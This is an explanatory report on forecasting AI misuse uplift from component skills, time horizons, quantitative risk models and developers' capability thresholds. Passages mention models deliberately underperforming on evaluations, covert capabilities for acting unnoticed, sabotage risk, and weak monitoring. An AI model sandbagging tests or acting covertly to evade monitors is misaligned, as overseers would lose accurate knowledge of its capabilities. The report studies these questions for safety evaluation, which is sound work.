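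Retries help too, especially when a failure doesn't destroy earlier progress. With a 90% chance of success at each step, 20 independent attempts at the whole task give about a 50% chance of at least one success. A model needs an average of 281 step attempts to finish if it starts again after every failure, but only about 36 if it keeps its progress and repeats just the failed step.

These calculations assume that someone can recognise a failure and make another attempt. In the laboratory trial, participants could try each task as often as they liked, but most still ran out of time on the harder ones. An attacker who fails on a defended network may alert the defenders and lose the chance to try again.

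A person can also take over the steps that a model does worst. Suppose 30 of a task's 32 steps succeed 99% of the time and the other two succeed half the time. The model alone completes about 18% of tasks. If a person does the two weak steps reliably, the completion rate rises to 74%. A person who introduces mistakes or overrules correct results lowers the rate.

### Time horizons

Forecasters can avoid multiplying the success rates of individual steps by testing models on whole tasks of different lengths. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) justifies this measure partly on the grounds that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

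Peters (2025) applied METR's method to cybersecurity and explains that the method borrows from item response theory. As in the MLTM, success depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, but METR's method measures difficulty as the logarithm of human completion time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which ability equals difficulty. Peters estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling about every five months and had reached six minutes by mid-2025, though most of his human completion times were AI-assisted estimates.

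AISI has since shortened its own estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons. The estimate was 8 months in November 2025 and, measured from late 2024, 4.7 months by February 2026. Horizons would become 2.8 times as long after a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI did not know whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

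METR's results on software tasks point to a similar pace. AISI used them to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at the same 80% success rate, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Doubling every four months would multiply time horizons by eight in a year. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

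The growth rate of time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. AISI left out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months for the period before Mythos Preview. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in human completion times changed METR's doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

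Even the trend is hard to measure for the newest models. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon without the limit. It had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

### What a horizon leaves out

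A time horizon summarizes each model's ability as a single number, so it can't show whether a model failed because it lacked a component skill or because it could not combine the skills it had. A four-hour task might consist of one very hard step or a hundred easy ones. Two models could have the same horizon even if one usually failed at hard steps and the other lost track of long plans.

AISI's cyber trend is also based on narrow tasks rather than ranges, because AISI had only two ranges when it estimated the trend. Some of the narrow tasks take experts many hours and must involve composition, but they are self-contained. This evidence is limited, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but did worse on The Last Ones, a range.

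Doubling a task's length may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily at most other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who expects every doubling of task length to require the same improvement in skill or composition could be wrong.

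The usual success rates also don't show whether a model is reliable enough for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR does not report a 99% horizon because this would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but they could be far shorter. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, and a single failure ruined the task, a 50% horizon of 10 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 9 minutes.

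Most of the tasks have answers that a program can check. METR's November update added more open-ended work, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Choosing what to do next is part of composition, so strong results on tasks with a clear goal may overstate how well a model would direct its own project.

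Time horizons on real work may be shorter too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they come from a commentator's own reconstruction and the tasks differ.

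Finally, horizons measure what a model does alone. A person using the model may fix a failing plan or misapply a good answer, so a forecast of uplift must also account for the user's effect on the result.

### From component scores to expected harm

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest one way to take that step. Researchers would run human trials on some models, then fit a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores:

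uplift ≈ β₁ × score₁ + β₂ × score₂ + …

They could then estimate uplift for a new model without running another full trial, and save human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. But the formula adds up each benchmark's contribution, so a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another. It has no term for how well a model combines skills. If the benchmarks test only component skills, two models with the same scores get the same forecast even if one combines those skills much better.

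Quantitative risk models go further and estimate harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each one multiplies four quantities:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Moderate changes compound here as well. If AI raised each quantity by half, expected harm would be about five times as high.

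Experts read a description of the hardest benchmark task that an AI can solve, then estimate how access to that AI would change each quantity. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this step relies on expert judgment because the links between capability and risk are too complex for a direct formula. Murray and colleagues used Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks of self-contained security tasks.

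For the chance of success, their models require every step of an attack to succeed, but they don't treat the main steps as independent. Experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one succeeded and that the AI has a given benchmark score, *B*:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1 | *B*) × P(step 2 | step 1, *B*) × P(step 3 | step 2, *B*) × …

This allows for dependence between neighbouring steps, as when an attacker who has managed one step is more likely to manage the next. It is exact if nobody can complete a step without completing all the earlier ones. Otherwise it is a simplification, because the chance of success at step 3 may also depend on what happened at step 1. Within a single step, when any of several methods would be enough, the models assume that the methods succeed or fail independently.

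Murray and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. They treat each step as either a full success or a failure. If an attack uses the same kind of step several times, experts give one probability for all of them, even though a method that worked once may make later uses easier.

These models have no separate term for composition. An expert who thinks an AI can help with every step but cannot connect the steps has to lower one of the conditional probabilities, or perhaps the number of attempts. Readers could not tell from the published figure why it was low, much as they cannot tell from a high slip parameter in DINA why people failed an item.

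The estimates are also uncertain. Nine cybersecurity experts assessed one of the nine scenarios, making estimates, discussing them and then revising them. Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts to assess the full set. On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Differences in total risk could exceed a factor of ten.

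In the models, the best AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm fell in the other two, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the original estimates without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants considered using superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, because domain experts are scarce. The participants left open whether superforecasters could usefully estimate how much a given AI capability helps with a specific step in a cyberattack.

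The laboratory trial tests forecasts of biological uplift, though not of biological harm. Before the results were known, subject-matter experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The forecast gain of 15 percentage points is well outside the trial's confidence interval, from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. The forecast ratio of 2.25 between the two groups' success rates is just inside the interval for that ratio, which is wide because so few people succeeded in either group.

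The researchers' own planning figures were also too high, because they overestimated how many people in the internet group would complete two of the tasks. They assumed 58.5% would complete core task 2 and 42% would complete core task 3, but the actual rates were 18% and 12%. Their figure for cell culture was close, at 53% against an actual 55%. The error did not come from treating the tasks as independent, since they allowed for a moderate correlation between cell culture and core task 3, which raised the group's expected completion rate from 13% to 18.8%.

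## Capability thresholds

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone can forecast harm accurately, and they tie those safeguards to capability thresholds. Whether a composition failure keeps a model below a threshold depends on how the developer defines the threshold. A model that has every component skill but can't combine them would cross a threshold defined by component skills but not one defined by completing the whole task alone. If the threshold is defined by uplift, the answer depends on whether the user can do the combining.

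### What the definitions require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets four thresholds. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest on December 2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025, has two levels. When OpenAI introduced them, it explained that High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

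| Developer | Threshold | What must be true | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background | Uplift |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team with the model can do, from end to end, what would otherwise require a world-leading specialist | Whole task, by people with the model |
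| Anthropic | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | A heavily relied-on AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Judgement of what is plausible |
| Anthropic | Automated AI research | The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Whole job, or a measured or expected effect |
| OpenAI (High) | Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices meaningful help towards a known threat | Uplift |
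| OpenAI (High) | Cybersecurity | The model automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Whole task or component skill |
| OpenAI (High) | AI self-improvement | The effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Uplift |
| Google DeepMind | Weapons and cyberattacks | The model helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm | Uplift |
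| Google DeepMind | Automated AI research | The model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Whole job |

None of these definitions is a checklist of component skills. OpenAI's cyber threshold comes closest, because a model needs to meet only one of its two conditions to cross it. For example, a model that could find and exploit flaws but not plan an attack would cross the threshold.

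Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a whole task, but the model only has to replace the scarce expertise, and a team does the rest. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading programmes, who could presumably do much of the planning. A composition failure when the model works alone is therefore weak evidence that the model is below this threshold.

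The research threshold has the most exact wording. Replacing the research staff counts only if the model costs no more than five times as much as the staff. Doubling the speed of progress means achieving in one year what would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale (computing power multiplied by improvements in algorithms), a doubled year would bring an 81-fold increase. The new pace must be double both the pace expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace sustained over at least three model generations. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the speedup.

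Anthropic's four thresholds don't include one for cyberattacks, where the public evidence on composition is best.

### Who decides that a model has crossed a threshold

These definitions state what must be true of a model, but not how to find out whether it is. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, notes that the framework does not discuss its capability tests in detail. So although developers mostly define thresholds by uplift or whole-task ability, they apply them by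 expert judgement.

Threshold decisions have come to rely more on judgement as models have become too capable for the tests to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, because the model had already reached the top of most autonomy tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged at the time that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

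The same threshold caused more difficulty in the autumn. METR, which had extensive non-public data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Four days later, on November 9, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

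Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so a developer can cross its own threshold based on a forecast, even if no model has demonstrated the ability.

OpenAI also acted before it was certain that a model had reached a capability threshold. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The announcement cites internal evaluations and expert assessments.

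### Safety margins

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, evaluators were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between a model that passed the tests and one that would be dangerous. The company dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

The margin proved hard to apply. In its review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had seriously understated what its models could do. But written reasoning and repeated attempts are among the things that made apparent composition failures disappear in controlled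 experiments, so leaving them out could make a model look further from a whole-task threshold than it is.

Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The current version gives no numerical margin. OpenAI's framework doesn't give one either, although treating a capability as present when nobody can rule it out has an effect similar to that of a margin.

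Google DeepMind's framework describes early warning evaluations with an alert threshold, set far enough below the critical level that a model could not cross the gap between one round of tests and the next. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

That margin may have to be very wide. Suppose a model completes a long, harmless task 1% of the time and is equally likely to fail at any point in it. If time horizons double every four months, roughly the pace of recent estimates for software tasks, they will be 2.8 times as long after six months, and a model at that point would complete the same task about 20% of the time. An evaluator who tests twice a year and wants a warning before success reaches 20% therefore has to detect a rate of 1%. A 95% chance of seeing even one success would require about 300 runs, which would cost about $25,000 at $85 a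 run, roughly what AISI paid for some of its long cyber runs. Testing component skills is a cheaper way to get a warning, if models reliably succeed on the parts before they succeed on the whole task.

### Should mastery of the parts count as a warning?

Google DeepMind comes closest to treating mastery of component skills as a reason to act. In 2025 it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on a "key skills" benchmark of cyber challenges. The model passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. Google DeepMind judged that a revised model might reach that level within the next few months, and accelerated its work on safeguards.

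The case for acting this early is that the component skills may be combined soon and in ways the developer doesn't control. Further training can make this possible, as can a larger token budget, better software around the model, or a person who knows the order of the steps. Safeguards also take time to build and test, so a developer that starts only when a model completes the whole task may have to delay a release or release the model without them.

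The opposing position is that developers should reserve costly safeguards for models that have demonstrated the whole task. None of the three frameworks adopts this as a general rule, but parts of them imply it. The first half of OpenAI's cyber threshold refers to complete operations. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The 2024 version replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests and faster preparation of safeguards, but would not trigger the safeguards themselves. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it originally listed did not justify the stronger safeguards.

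Much of the evidence on composition supports this position. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on most of Irregular's single tasks than on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios. In the laboratory trial, novices with AI help did better on most individual steps than those without it, but no more of them finished all three core tasks. In both cases, a developer that treated success on the parts as equivalent to success on the whole would have greatly overestimated the risk.

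Overestimating risk can lead a developer to needlessly restrict its models or, worse, stop training them. Anthropic's protections against known weapons include automated filters, and the company exempts some trusted users from them, presumably because the filters get in the way of legitimate work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that early versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The current policy commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead in building highly capable models and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

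Those who favour early warning can reply that a model may succeed at a whole task with no partial successes beforehand. On Zero Energy, results went straight from complete failure with GPT-5.6 Sol to complete success with GPT-6 Astra, so a developer waiting for a few successes there would never have seen them. OpenAI's August announcement, by contrast, came months before AISI published those results.

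But the component scores would not have shown when to act either. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored highly on most of the component tasks, so a warning based on them would have applied to that model too, and perhaps to earlier ones. If every frontier model passes the component tasks, the results no longer distinguish a model that is close to completing the whole task from one that is far from it.

An approach like Anthropic's checkpoint could accommodate both concerns. Mastery of the component skills could trigger limited responses, such as running end-to-end tests and preparing safeguards, while the most disruptive measures would require stronger evidence. Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to supplement its research threshold with earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding protections.

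The weight given to component skills should also depend on how easily someone could supply whatever else the full task requires. In cybersecurity, an agent's software can already supply much of this, so a model that has all the component skills may be close to carrying out a full attack. A laboratory novice also needs manual skill and judgement, which a better prompt does not provide. The case for early safeguards is therefore stronger for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, at least while people have to do the physical steps.

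### Lower bounds and upper bounds

In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. If a model completes a task under fair conditions, it is at least that capable. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may be underperforming deliberately, or the evaluator may not have found the prompt, tools or budget that would bring the ability out. Nobody can try every combination, and people keep discovering better ones after a model's release.

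They accept that evaluations can assess some misuse risks if evaluators try hard enough. If skilled evaluators with generous resources can't get a model to help with a task, a typical malicious user probably can't either. They are more pessimistic about evaluating AI systems that act on their own, and about using today's tests to forecast what future models can do.

Repeated testing can set a statistical bound on a model's success rate under the conditions tested. If a model fails all of 30 independent attempts, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 10%. At a rate just below that limit, someone who could make 50 independent attempts would still almost certainly succeed at least once. The bound also doesn't apply to a different prompt or a larger budget.

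Evaluators report a composition failure when a model can perform each component skill but can't combine them. The first result sets a lower bound on the model's capability, and it holds if the tests were sound. The second is treated as an upper bound, but the evaluators have shown only that the model did not combine the skills with the tools, budget and number of attempts they allowed. For a safety decision, the first result is therefore more secure, and it is also the one that suggests risk.

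In practice, some failures are much more reassuring than others. A model that fails simple versions of a task, even with generous help and many attempts, is less likely to have the ability undetected than one that fails only at the last step. Applied strictly, without this distinction, the argument would mean that no test could ever show a model to be safe, and developers would have to treat every capability as present.

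Public use can provide further evidence, because a model's users try far more prompts and tools than evaluators can. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. Developers don't have this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, or for models they use only internally.

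METR's October 2026 review shows how much a judgement of low risk can depend on negative results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its main claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to act without being noticed. The limitations Anthropic lists include the possibility that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

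Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

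The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. Their conclusion also covers every kind of limited capability, not just composition failure. It implies that if a model is safe mainly because it can't do something, whether because of composition failure or another limitation, the developer has to find out promptly when that changes.

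### When a finding expires

Evidence that a model can't do something may stop being valid when the developer releases a new checkpoint, trains the model further or lets it use more tokens, whereas evidence that it can remains valid for that model. A newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, reinforcement learning on Qu's small models and larger token budgets on The Last Ones have each changed results on whole tasks.

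Anthropic's policy used to have a fixed rule for retesting. From October 2024, the company had to do a full assessment whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months of post-training improvements had accumulated. The post-training interval had previously been three months. Anthropic had missed that deadline once, by three days, and found that such frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests.

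The current version replaces this rule with a schedule for publishing risk assessments:

| Situation | What Anthropic must publish |
|---|---|
| Every three to six months | A Risk Report on all publicly deployed models and certain internal ones |
| It publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed | An analysis of that model's risks |
| It determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | An analysis within 30 days |

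A Risk Report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, and Anthropic doesn't have to issue one with every new model. None of these rules mentions a larger token budget or a set amount of post-training. Further training matters only if Anthropic decides the resulting model is significantly more capable or more dangerous.

A model that has become better only at combining its skills may get nearly the same scores as before on component tests. A developer using those scores to decide whether to test further could conclude that the model is not significantly more capable, and so never run the end-to-end test that would reveal the improvement. Including at least one whole task in the initial check would reduce this risk.

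OpenAI's framework covers more kinds of change. It applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially advance what AI can do, and to minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them train it further or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the model), if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies as a result. A much larger token budget might qualify, but the framework leaves that to OpenAI's judgement.

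Under its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The later framework calls for testing the company's most powerful models regularly, but at no fixed interval, and for testing any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. Both companies have replaced numerical triggers with their own judgment, which lets them respond to unexpected changes but makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a test is overdue.

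The thresholds can also go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI considered its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. Anthropic has revised the definition of its research threshold twice since February 2026, in April and July, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July revision, a steady or slowing rate of progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The same model might therefore get a different result under a different version of the definition.
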